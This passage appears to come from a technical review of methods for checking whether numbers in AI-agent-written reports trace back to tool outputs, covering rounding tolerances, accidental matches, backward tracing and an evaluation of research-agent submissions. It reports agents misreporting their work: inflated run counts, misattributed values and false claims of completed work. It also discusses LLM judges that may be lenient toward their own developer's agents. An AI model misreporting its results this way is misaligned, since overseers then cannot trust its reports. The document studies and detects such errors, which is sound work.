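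Picking out the exact source is much harder. In the main test, the router chose correctly for 86% of the 260 claims that had a known source, but it never had more than two sources to choose from. Its accuracy fell to 50% on a harder test that Alvarez and colleagues then built from 59 questions, with about ten candidate sources per claim, many on the same topic. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for the harder test.

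They also report "source-plus-relation" accuracy, which requires both the right source and the right verdict on how that source relates to the claim. It fell from 0.681 in the main test to 0.229. F1 for blocking rose slightly, to 0.846, because it counts only whether ProvenanceGuard blocked the claim, and a block can be correct even if the router chose the wrong source.

Source-plus-relation accuracy was lowest, at 0.127, for claims where a wrong candidate was a chart on the same topic, often another patient's. A table of similar compounds is difficult in much the same way, because the outputs for compounds A and B differ in little besides the name and the numbers. Accuracy was also low, at 0.179, for claims that counted or summarized records. Two models that Alvarez and colleagues trained on this kind of task reached 0.478 on a slightly different set of claims from the same questions, so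 improvement is possible, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

Another approach lets a claim have several sources. *Atomic Information Flow* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits every tool output into small facts, labels each with the tool it came from, and puts them all in one list. A language model then matches each fact in the answer to any number of facts in the list. With this method, the potency ratio could be linked to both binding results.

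In a check of 50 examples, people agreed with 92% of the matches. But the tests used documents in place of real tool calls. The method also did worse when the answer was wrong, which is when a reader most needs to find the source. On one set of questions that require combining documents, F1 for finding the right sources was 82% for correct answers and 64% for incorrect ones.

### Repairing blocked answers

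When ProvenanceGuard blocks an answer, it tries to repair it by rewriting a claim to fit the evidence, correcting the source, or deleting claims it can't support. It then checks the new version. If something still fails, it replaces the remaining unverified content with a cautious response that makes no factual claim.

ProvenanceGuard passed 108 of the 281 answers and blocked 173. The repair loop "resolved" all 173, but it used the cautious response for 144 of them and resolved only 29 (17%) without it. The perfect resolution rate means very little, because an answer that makes no claims will pass any test for unsupported claims.

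ProvenanceGuard blocked every answer to the 59 harder questions. It rebuilt 47 of them using only text from the evidence, removed the blocked claims from 10, and needed the cautious response for only two. The same checker judged the repairs, and passing it doesn't show that an answer is still complete or useful. Some of the deleted claims were probably true, since ProvenanceGuard blocked many supported claims in the main test.

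For a scientific report, showing the author the blocked claims and the evidence would be safer than letting software delete the claims. If software deleted the toxicity claim from the report on A and B, for example, readers would not learn that the prediction failed.

### Finding the step that introduced the error

Many systems pass results through several models before anyone reads them. Suppose one model summarizes the predictor outputs in notes and another writes the report from those notes. If the notes misstate A's log S as −4.7, the report can copy them perfectly and still be wrong. To prevent similar errors, a developer needs to know that this one started in the notes.

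*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) finds the faulty step by working backwards from the final output. It records which texts were used to write each later text. A language model picks out the relevant sentences from the texts used to write the final output and judges whether they support the claim. It then repeats the check on the texts those were made from, until it reaches the original sources or the claim fails a set number of times in a row. In the example, the notes support the claim about A but the predictor output doesn't, so the error probably entered when the first model wrote the notes.

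VeriTrail's macro-F1 was 84.5 on summaries of 22 books and 79.5 on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles, compared with 62.2 and 72.1 for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. In the book summaries, it traced 47% of the errors it correctly detected to the middle of three summarizing stages and 32% to the last. The evidence for these locations is that different versions of VeriTrail largely agreed on them, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people who had traced the errors by hand.

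Language models given a whole trace have been poor at identifying the step responsible for a wrong final answer. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested 13 models on this task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for guessing. For errors in using tools, such as a missing call or an incorrect input, five commercial models averaged 11.6%, compared with 7.2% for guessing.

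All of these models are now well out of date. Liu and colleagues also made the test harder by removing traces on which four language models agreed. They define a hallucination as a wrong final answer, so an agent that faithfully reported a tool's mistake would count as hallucinating. Their most useful finding may be that GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the trace one step at a time, although this used more than three times as many tokens.

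*Tokengeist* (2026) also worked backwards in stages, through conversations between users and agents. Tracing a hallucinated phrase to the earlier turn that led to it this way improved F1 by 40 to 50 points over scoring all the earlier turns in a single pass. However, the method often failed to find the evidence that would have corrected the phrase. If an agent repeats an outdated value, for example, the method finds the outdated value, which a developer may want, but not the later correction, which someone correcting the report needs.

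*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies backward tracing to three systems in which several agents search the web and write a cited report. The method first tests each faulty sentence in the report against only the material received by the last agent, which wrote the sentence. If that agent represented and cited its material correctly, the method follows the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and tests again. On 50 sentences, the verdicts for single agents matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

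In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were traced to the orchestrator, the agent that puts the report together. Its share was this high even though it made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the agents that wrote its research notes. One reason is that many of those notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that fails, so if two agents mishandled the same sentence, the error is attributed to the later one. Most of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and about 30% were hallucinations. The study covered only running text, not tables of numbers.

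AI-Q's most reliable material was text copied from single web pages, with a mistake rate of 3.8%, so Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator these extracts instead of the research notes. The share of claims that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no significant change in report quality. The first gain is uncertain because both percentages have a standard error of about four points. Even so, the change is easy to copy in a scientific agent, where the model that writes the report can work from the predictor's own output instead of another model's notes.

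## When does a reported number count as equal to a returned value?

A number in a report is rarely written exactly as the tool returned it. A tool may return 0.87487 where the report gives 0.8749, or 0.0804 where the report gives 8.04%. If the binding predictor had returned 4e-08 M for compound B, the agent could correctly write 40 nM. A checker therefore has to find the numbers in the text, convert them and the returned values to a common form, and decide how large a difference to allow.

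### Finding the numbers

Many research agents write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, so a checker can read the source file instead of the finished page. The checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It keeps the surrounding 160 characters as context for a number in prose, and the row label, column heading and caption for a number in a table. It also expands macros, short names that stand for text defined elsewhere. One agent in *Into the Unknown* kept its results in a file of macros and wrote a script that formatted these and the values in the result files to the same number of decimals, then compared them.

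A checker also has to skip numbers that aren't results, such as years. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker skips whole numbers and any number with fewer than two significant digits. The checker in *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) reruns a short program that the agent writes for each number, and skips only whole numbers below 10. It would check B's IC50 of 40 nM, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker would skip. Both would skip the "six" in the potency ratio.

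Punctuation causes a surprising share of failures. In one set of Nguyen and Bagci's experiments, 35 new numbers failed the check. In 12 cases the checker had misread the typesetting, such as a thousands comma inside braces or a minus sign set apart from its digits. Only three numbers really didn't match what the agent's program returned. (The other 20 broke rules about how to write the program, and the released version reads the typesetting correctly.)

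Conventions for writing numbers also vary by field and country. *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from documents, has to convert negative numbers written in parentheses, Indian digit grouping, and amounts in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). Losing a minus sign would turn A's log S of −3.2 into 3.2, or about 1,600 moles per litre, which is impossible.

### The rounding interval

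Rounding to three decimals turns every value between 0.8745 and 0.8755 into 0.875. A report that gives 0.875 is therefore consistent with any returned value in that interval. If the report gives *v* with *d* decimals and the tool returned *u*, they match when

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

Including both ends of the interval avoids having to decide whether 0.8745 rounds up or down. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also widen the interval by one part in a billion because computers store most decimals inexactly. For example, 0.29 × 100 comes out as 28.999999999999996 in ordinary computer arithmetic.

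The rule is strict enough to catch small slips. One of Nguyen and Bagci's agents printed 15.04 as 15.1, and their checker flagged it.

Trailing zeros after the decimal point show how precisely a number was reported. A reported 0.1 matches returned values from 0.05 to 0.15, while 0.1000 matches only those from 0.09995 to 0.10005. A checker that converts the text to a number before counting its decimals loses this distinction. Trailing zeros in whole numbers are ambiguous because they may come from rounding. If a predictor returned 252.3 nM and the agent wrote 250, the agent may have rounded to the nearest ten, but a checker that counts decimals accepts only 249.5 to 250.5 and flags the number.

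In scientific notation, the interval has to scale with the exponent. The last digit of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ is in the 10⁻¹⁰ place, so the number covers values from 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. A program that counts one decimal place but ignores the exponent would allow a difference of 0.05, which would accept a value a million times too large.

Percentages carry a similar risk. The safe method is to multiply the returned fraction by 100 before comparing, so 0.0804 becomes 8.04. If the program instead divides the reported 8.04% by 100 but still allows a difference of 0.005, it accepts any returned value from 7.54% to 8.54%. Result files may store either fractions or percentages, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues try the returned value both as it stands and multiplied by 100. As a result, a reported "0.5%" matches a returned 0.5 that meant 50%.

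These comparisons work best if the tool saved its unrounded result. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests claims in research papers, left seven claims undecided because only rounded numbers were available. One was a 21.8-point gain, from 57.3 to 79.1. Rounding could put each of those two numbers off by up to 0.05, so their difference could be off by up to 0.1, twice the maximum error from rounding a gain to one decimal place.

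### Units, error bars and "about"

To compare values with units, a checker can use a registry, a table of units and their conversions. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a rule-based verifier that extracts each value with its unit and first compares the units' dimensions. It rejects 12 mg/mL as a restatement of 12 nM because one measures mass per volume and the other moles per volume. If the dimensions agree, it converts the values and treats them as equal when they are within 1% of each other.

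Zhang's small language model, trained to find such errors, did well on the main benchmark but accepted only 36.5% of 181 correct restatements in other units, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K. The rule-based verifier accepted 48.1%, although it was built to convert units, so it probably failed at other steps, such as extraction. Training the small model on more examples of this kind raised its score to 98.2%.

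Converting Celsius to kelvin requires adding an offset, so a checker that only multiplies will miss a match between the two units. A 1% margin is generous for temperatures in kelvin. At 368.15 K (95 °C), it is 3.7 degrees, so a checker would count 95 °C and 98 °C as equal.

A result such as 0.874 ± 0.012 contains two numbers, and a checker needs to match each one to a returned value. The 0.012 might be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. The checker has to know which one the report gives, because five runs with a standard deviation of 0.012 have a standard error of about 0.005. The checker should not use the 0.012 as a tolerance for the mean. It describes how much the experiment varied, so 0.880 is still a mismatch if the tool returned 0.874.

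Words such as "about" allow some extra room, but people disagree on how much. Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015), in *Natural language of uncertainty*, asked online workers for the smallest and largest values that various phrases could mean. "About", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" gave almost identical results. For "about", 48% of the ranges were narrower than the rounding interval, which for "about 2300" is 2250 to 2350.

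*Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013) found that words like "about" make non-round numbers seem less precise but don't change how people read round numbers, which already seem approximate. Any fixed tolerance for "about" is therefore a choice by whoever writes the checker. The claim that B is "about six times" as potent as A doesn't need a tolerance, because the ratio, 6.25, rounds to 6.

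### The four policies of Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) turns these choices into explicit rules. A data source returns records, which Solatorio calls "claims". Each record has an identifier, a quantity, an entity, a date, a value and a unit. The model wraps each number it writes in a tag with the identifier of the record the number came from. The software that displays the answer looks up the record, compares the two values and marks the number as verified if they match.

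In the formulas below, *v̂* is the reported number in the record's unit and *v\** is the stored value. All the examples except the one for aliases use economic growth in the Philippines.

| Policy | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | *v̂* = *v\** | 5.7 passes against 5.7, but 5.69 fails against 5.69201612823412 |
| Rounded | round_d(*v̂*) = round_d(*v\**), for *d* decimals | 5.69 passes against 5.69201612823412 if *d* = 2 |
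| Alias | *v̂* × *s* = *v\** for some permitted scale *s* | "12 thousand" passes against 12,000, with *s* = 1,000 |
| Tolerance with a qualifier | *v\** − *m* ≤ *v̂* ≤ *v\** + *m*, where *m* is the larger of δ and ρ × abs(*v\**), and the text includes a word such as "about" | "About 6" passes against 5.7 if δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0, but 6 alone fails |

The developer or the data provider decides which policies apply, and a number needs to pass only one of them. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and agreement to one decimal place for economic growth.

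The rounded policy rounds both numbers to *d* decimal places. With *d* = 0, a reported 5.51 passes against a stored 6.49 because both become 6. Setting *d* to the number of decimal places in the reported number is safer. The alias policy requires exact equality after scaling, so "362 billion" fails against 361,751,145,451.597. Agents often scale and round in one step, so a checker has to allow for both at once.

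A number without a tag stays unverified, even if it is correct. The display shows it without a mark, while a tagged number that fails the check gets a warning. The system is therefore safe when the model omits a tag, but its coverage depends on how consistently the model adds tags. Solatorio says that early experiments were encouraging but gives no figures.

The paper proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a record under the policy, that a correctly tagged number always gets the mark if it matches, and that loosening the policy never removes a mark. These results follow almost directly from how the verifier works. The more practical guarantee is that the model can't fake verification by typing a tick beside a number, because the display software controls where the marks go.

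The proofs don't cover the sentence around the number. If the agent writes that A's log S is −4.7 and tags the number with B's record, the values match and the number gets its mark. A reader who opens the record could see that it belongs to B, but the software wouldn't flag the mismatch. The proofs also don't show that the stored value is true. Solatorio leaves calculated values to future work, so the potency ratio and the pIC50 would both stay unverified.

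### Why a match means less as outputs grow

Without tags, the simplest checker accepts a number if it matches anything in the outputs. Suppose the tools returned *N* independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the report contains a wrong number with three decimals, chosen at random. Its rounding interval is 0.001 wide, so any one returned value has a probability of 0.999 of falling outside it. The probability that all of them do is 0.999ᴺ, and the probability of at least one accidental match is

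*P* = 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

For *N* = 2,000 this is about 86%. Only 693 values are enough to make an accidental match as likely as not.

With *d* decimal places, the formula becomes *P* = 1 − (1 − 10⁻ᵈ)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e^(−*N*/10ᵈ). Reporting one more decimal place therefore lowers *P* about as much as searching a tenth as many values.

| Values searched | Two decimals | Three decimals | Four decimals |
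|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 86% | 18% |
| 20,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

Real outputs aren't spread evenly. If 2,000 accuracies all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, a wrong accuracy in that range is almost certain to match one of them, even with three decimals. Repeated values make a chance match less likely than the number of outputs suggests, because a thousand copies of one number match no more values than a single copy does. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 88% of the deliberately wrong values they tested matched a returned value.

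Accepting alternative forms of a number makes a false match more likely. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts solar-cell data from papers and then searches each paper for the extracted number. For an efficiency of 21.3%, it accepts "21.3", "21.30", "0.213" or "21%". The first three differ only in format, but finding "21%" doesn't support the final ".3", because a report may round a source's number but can't add digits to it.

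Narrowing the search for a matching value is usually better than printing more digits, which is easy if the tool returned them but makes a report harder to read. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for financial agents, checks each number only against the call, field or run the agent references, so a matching value from another run doesn't count. *ScientistOne* (2026), a research agent, searches the cited log line and the three lines on either side. If those seven lines hold 20 values between 0 and 1, the chance that a random three-decimal error matches one of them falls to 2%.

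*Nomad* (2026), which also generates research reports, starts with a narrow search. If it finds no match, it widens the search to sources cited in the same section, then to every source in the report. This allows correct numbers with misplaced citations to match, but a wrong number eventually gets as many chances to match as it would in a broad search.

### Loose and strict tolerances

Some checkers allow a fixed percentage difference instead of using the rounding interval. A 1% tolerance wrongly accepts a reported 0.875 when the tool returned 0.880. It also wrongly rejects a reported 0.04 when the tool returned 0.0437, which rounds to 0.04.

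*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research agent that checks the numbers in its tables with a 1% tolerance and blanks out any that fail. The agent also stores rounded versions of its results, so correctly rounded numbers should pass. But around 0.875, the tolerance is 17.5 times as wide as the rounding interval, which raises the chance of an accidental match among 200 values from 18% to 97%.

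Percentage tolerances are especially misleading for logarithms. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts a result as reproduced if it is within 5% of the original. That may be reasonable for repeating an analysis, where small differences are normal. But a log S of −4.5 is within 5% of −4.7, even though it represents a 58% higher solubility.

At the other extreme, *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, ignores trailing zeros but marks 0.12 wrong when the answer is 0.125, unless the question specifies a tolerance. A rule like this would flag most of the rounded numbers in scientific reports, and a reader who sees dozens of false alarms may stop checking them.

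The rounding interval is a better default because its width depends on how many digits the agent printed. It doesn't fully remove the trade-off, since a reported 0.9 still matches any returned value from 0.85 to 0.95, and a narrower interval would reject correctly rounded numbers. Searching 20 returned values instead of 2,000 reduces accidental matches without rejecting correctly rounded numbers, provided the right value is among the 20.

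## Is a claim supported if its number appears somewhere in the outputs?

Most wrong numbers match something in an agent's files, so a match is weak evidence that a number is right. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this on numbers they had labelled by hand in agent-written papers. A checker that accepted any number found in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. They also built a checker that uses the words around a number to identify which result it describes. It is usually right when it accepts a number, but it fails to accept most of the correct ones.

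### The papers and the labels

The papers come from *Into the Unknown*. In each of its fifteen tasks, an agent receives a scientist's paper in a field such as quantum computing or plasma physics, its code and data, and a direction for a follow-up study. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, tests each submission's integrity by checking whether it honestly describes the work behind it, and 21 of the 135 submissions passed. The organizers published the agents' working directories, so other researchers can look for the run behind each number.

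An agent might fail that test by inventing results or by misreporting real ones. The judge's verdicts point mostly to misreporting. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria that compare the paper with the code and 38% of those that trace numbers to recorded outputs, but only 1% of those that check for hard-coded results. Typically, a paper claims 400 passes through the training data where the logs show 320, or ten repetitions where the agent ran nine. More seriously, the judge found false claims of completed work in 68 submissions.

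Those verdicts all come from one language model, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions themselves. (One of the 18 contained no number that their program could extract.)

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A recorded result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The agent's files contain the value, but only as a result of something else, such as another run or another metric | 47 |
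| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |

For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's files, and could open other files as well. The checker's verdicts stayed hidden. One annotator labelled everything, and a second labelled 48 of the 72 numbers in the final test sample. They chose the same label for 93.8% of these, which gives a Cohen's κ of 0.89. (On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

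That figure is a little high because the first annotator had changed four labels after an AI-assisted review showed that they broke the written rules. With the original labels, κ is 0.75. The same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels and gave only 75% of them the same label. Both annotators are co-authors of the study, though they worked without seeing each other's labels.

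### Real values in the wrong place

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files but measured something other than what the claim described. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the checker had accepted, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

| Mistake | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different test |
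| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean over three runs | The value from one run |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for one kind of input | An error of 0.1437 for another kind |
| Unrelated line | An overhead of 1.57 times | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

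Most of these look like slips a person might make when copying from a messy folder. The exception is the timer reading, which an agent would have no obvious reason to report as an overhead. The two numbers probably agree by chance.

We can't tell from the headline figure alone whether agents misattribute numbers more often than they invent them, because an invented number can match something in the files by chance. About 88% of the researchers' deliberately wrong values did. So if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have matched something anyway, and the annotators could have labelled them "wrong source".

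The kind of match is better evidence of whether a number was misattributed or matched by coincidence. Coincidence is much less likely when a paper's fidelity for the new method equals the baseline's recorded fidelity than when it equals a timer value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that only a few matches were to unrelated lines, which supports their view that misattribution is the main problem, but they don't give a count for each pattern.

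Of the six numbers labelled "not found", some come from earlier literature, some appear to be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved, and some have no candidate source. The files can't prove that an agent made up any of them.

### How the checker works

The checker is deterministic and uses no language model. It extracts each number in a paper and the words around it, then builds a list of evidence from the agent's files.

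Only files that programs write as results count as evidence, including JSON, CSV tables, logs and plain-text output. The paper itself, the code and any Markdown notes don't count, because an agent can type whatever it likes into them. (At first the checker did read a rendered copy of the paper, so a number could support itself. The researchers noticed this during labelling and fixed it before they drew the final test sample.)

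The checker stores every number in an evidence file as an entry, along with the words that identify it. These are the keys that lead to the value in JSON, the column heading and first cells of the row in a CSV table, and the whole line in a log. They also include the file's path. The checker sets aside bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers and CSV files of more than 200 rows, because a summary result rarely appears in raw data.

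For each reported number, the checker finds every remaining entry whose value rounds to it. It then scores how well the words fit. Let *C* be the set of meaningful words around the reported number and *E* the set of words that identify an entry. The context score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

where |*C* ∩ *E*| is the number of words that the two sets share and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of different words in the two sets together. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Dividing by the combined size keeps an entry with a long, generic description from scoring well against every sentence. The checker keeps the best score among the matching entries, *S*, and requires it to be at least 0.12.

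A good score can still be a coincidence when a file holds many similar numbers under similar names. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong values near the reported one. They differ from it by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place, in both directions. For 0.4583 they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. Each decoy keeps the original surrounding words, so only the value changes. The checker then calculates

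*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least *S*) / (1 + number of decoys).

If the reported number outscores all ten decoys, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one decoy ties or beats it, *p* is 2/11, or about 0.18. The strict version of the checker requires *p* to be at most 0.1, so a single tie is enough to fail the check.

The number then gets one of three verdicts. It is "certified" if *S* is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1, "untraced" if no entry outside the bulk data matches its value, and "unattributed" if such an entry matches but the score or the decoy test fails.

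One paper in the benchmark reports a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two output entries match, and the better one is 0.87487 under the key "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. None of the decoys scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for a "raw-sensor encoder". This value matches 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. But the best match is a configuration setting that scores only 0.11, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. The annotators agreed with both verdicts, labelling the first number "traceable" and the second "wrong source", although the second number's score was only 0.01 below the threshold.

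### The checker on compounds A and B

The checker can also certify a misattributed value. In the invented report on compounds A and B, suppose the solubility predictor saved its results in a JSON file, and the report gives A's log S as −4.7, which is B's value. Counting "log S" as one word, the words around the number are "compound", "A", "solubility" and "log S". B's entry has the same words except for "B" in place of "A". The two sets share three words out of five, so the score is 3 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.67. The decoys run from −5.7 to −3.7 and match nothing, so the checker certifies the false claim. A's entry matches the words perfectly, but the checker skips it because its value is −3.2, not −4.7.

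The wrong number is the only one in the report that would pass the check. The checker skips the 40 and the "six", and the pIC50 of 7.4 appears in no output.

The checker should do better with more compounds. In a screen of a hundred, some of the decoys would match the log S of other compounds. Those entries would also score about 0.67, tying with B's, so the checker would leave −4.7 unattributed. A's correct value would score 1 and still pass. But if the predictor saved more than 200 compounds in one CSV file, the checker would treat the whole file as bulk data and certify nothing from it. A scientist using this method on a large screen would have to change that rule.

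### How accurate the checks were

The next table compares several versions of the checker on the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims, of which 158 were traceable. A positive verdict means "traceable". The last column gives the share of certainly wrong values that each version accepted. These values differ from the reported number by 7 units in the last place, so they are not among the ten decoys the checker uses for its verdicts.

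| Rule | Accepted | Of those, traceable | Precision | Recall | Wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 100% | 71.7% |
| Context score of at least 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 92% | 60% | 18.9% |
| Decoy test, with no minimum score | 120 | 104 | 87% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoy test (strict) | 85 | 78 | 92% | 49% | 1.3% |

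Simple value matching rejected only three of the 53 unsupported numbers. Its precision was 76%, compared with 75% for accepting every number.

Of the strict checker's 85 certifications, 78 were correct (95% interval for precision, 84% to 97%). On submissions that the researchers held out until the rules were final, 27 of 29 were correct. The researchers also fixed the strict thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to the labels.

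The checker's weak point is recall. The 49% recall in the table is too high for a typical paper because the sample contains extra certified numbers. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker finds about a third of traceable numbers and certifies about 23% of all the claims it examines.

Most of the reduction in misattribution comes from the context score. Adding the decoy test removes 18 more numbers from the accepted list, but 17 of those were traceable. The decoy test is much more useful against values that appear nowhere in the record, where it cuts false acceptances from 18.9% to 1.3%. Whether this justifies the lost recall depends on how often agents invent numbers. The researchers keep both tests by default because they think a checker shouldn't certify values that aren't in the record.

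### Why "not verified" doesn't mean "false"

The strict checker left 126 of the labelled numbers uncertified. Of these, 80 were traceable and 46 were unsupported, so a reader who treated every uncertified number as an error would be wrong about most of them. In the corrected estimates, traceable numbers made up 57% of uncertified claims in the final test sample and 72% in the earlier one.

The researchers examined 37 of the traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker ranked the correct entry above every decoy, but the entry's context score fell just below the threshold of 0.12. This usually happened in sentences that report several results, because words about the other results lower the score. A single extra word can make the difference. An entry with four identifying words, two of which appear in the sentence, scores 0.125 if the context has 15 meaningful words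 and 0.118 if it has 16.

In another six cases, the decoys matched just as well, which tends to happen in dense grids of similar results. In the remaining 18, a different entry scored best, often a log line or an entry with a generic name.

These causes suggest that agents could make their own numbers easier to verify by saving them under descriptive names. A result saved as "half_chain_entropy_bits" is easier to connect to a sentence about half-chain entropy than one saved as "value" or "result_2". Looser thresholds help less. The loosest version the researchers tested, which accepts any context score and allows one decoy to tie, raised recall in the final test sample from 34% to 55%. However, precision fell from 95% to 89%, and the share of certainly wrong values it accepted rose from 1.3% to 8.7%.

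### Embeddings and language models

Counting shared words seems crude, so the researchers also tried comparing sentence embeddings. They tested both methods on 129 real claims not used for tuning. With a threshold chosen to match the strict checker's precision, the embedding version accepted 21 numbers, while the checker accepted 57. Adding the decoy test to the embedding version raised its count to 54 but lowered its precision to 74%.

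Their explanation is that the exact words matter in result files. For example, the key for a standard deviation, "rel_l2_std", differs from the key for the corresponding mean by only a few letters. This seems plausible, although they tested only one embedding model, a small general-purpose model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A model trained on code or data files might do better.

A language model was much better than the checker at finding traceable numbers. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries, the same material the annotators saw by default. Of the 129 numbers, 94 were traceable, and the model accepted 91 of those, a recall of 97%. Its precision was 89%, the same as the checker's on these numbers.

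But across all the labelled claims, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were real values from the wrong source.

The two methods make different mistakes, so combining them helps. This table groups the 129 numbers by which method accepted them. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Accepted by | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|
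| Both | 52 | 51 |
| The language model only | 50 | 40 |
| The checker only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 22 | 3 |

When both methods accepted a number, it was almost always traceable. The language model was also right all five times that it rejected a number the checker had certified, so it is worth running even on certified numbers.

In the bottom row, 19 of the 22 numbers that both methods rejected were unsupported. Failing the checker alone is poor evidence of an error, but failing both methods is a good reason to look at a number first. The counts are small, though, and the language model worked from the entries that the checker's search had selected. If that search misses the right entry, both methods may reject a correct number.

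### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the strict checker across the whole benchmark and got results for 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Value matching would hardly have distinguished the agents, because on average at least 93% of each agent's numbers occur somewhere in its files.

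Part of the gap probably comes from clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files, although the researchers attribute it to how traceable the agents' numbers are. They argue that the checker reads every agent's files about equally well, because in the labelled sample it found 50% of the traceable numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the others. This is weak evidence because they drew about 40% of each submission's sample from certified numbers, which pushes all the agents toward the same figure. If the checker certifies 63% of Sol's numbers and nine-tenths of those certifications are correct, it must find more than half of Sol's traceable numbers, against about a third for the sample as a whole. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also comes from only four submissions and 113 numbers.

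In the submissions that the checker could process, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% of the judge's integrity criteria, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. One possible reason is that the judge applies only two or three number-tracing criteria to each submission, so an agent that reported its headline results correctly could be careless with the rest and still score almost as well. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, since some of the uncertified Opus numbers they read by hand were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences.

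### A second judge

The integrity verdicts depend on which model is the judge. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the benchmark's own prompt, criteria and grading code. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Opus passed seven and Astra passed one.

A submission has to meet every integrity criterion to pass, so a disagreement about one criterion can reverse the verdict. The judges agreed on 81% of the individual criteria, with a κ of only 0.38.

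Some of the difference may be noise, because Opus graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. *Into the Unknown* ran each judge four times on 52 submissions, and Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Opus. The official verdicts also combine four runs and count a tie as a failure, which makes them a little stricter than a single run.

Both judges found the fewest faults in submissions by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by open-weight agents, with Anthropic's in between. Compared with Astra, Opus was most lenient toward agents from Anthropic, its own developer. Its failure rate was 8.6 percentage points lower than Astra's for Anthropic's agents and 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't establish favouritism. Opus also had little room to be more lenient with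 OpenAI's agents, which had failed only 3.5% of the criteria under Astra. No expert settled the disagreements, so the results don't show which judge is more accurate.

### Results from other settings

All these results come from one benchmark of computational research, and the checker relies on LaTeX papers and machine-readable result files. Studies of other material also find that value matching works badly, but they describe different errors.

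Nguyen and Bagci repeated the test with wrong values on papers written from ten code repositories, each with between 3,217 and 579,052 values to search. Their search required some shared words as well as a matching value, but it still matched 91.2% of the numbers they had shifted, compared with 94.8% of the real ones. When they also required the match to beat nearby decoys, only 1.2% of the shifted numbers and 7.4% of the real ones passed. Decoys clearly help to separate real numbers from wrong ones, but on large repositories a test like this may confirm very few of the real numbers.

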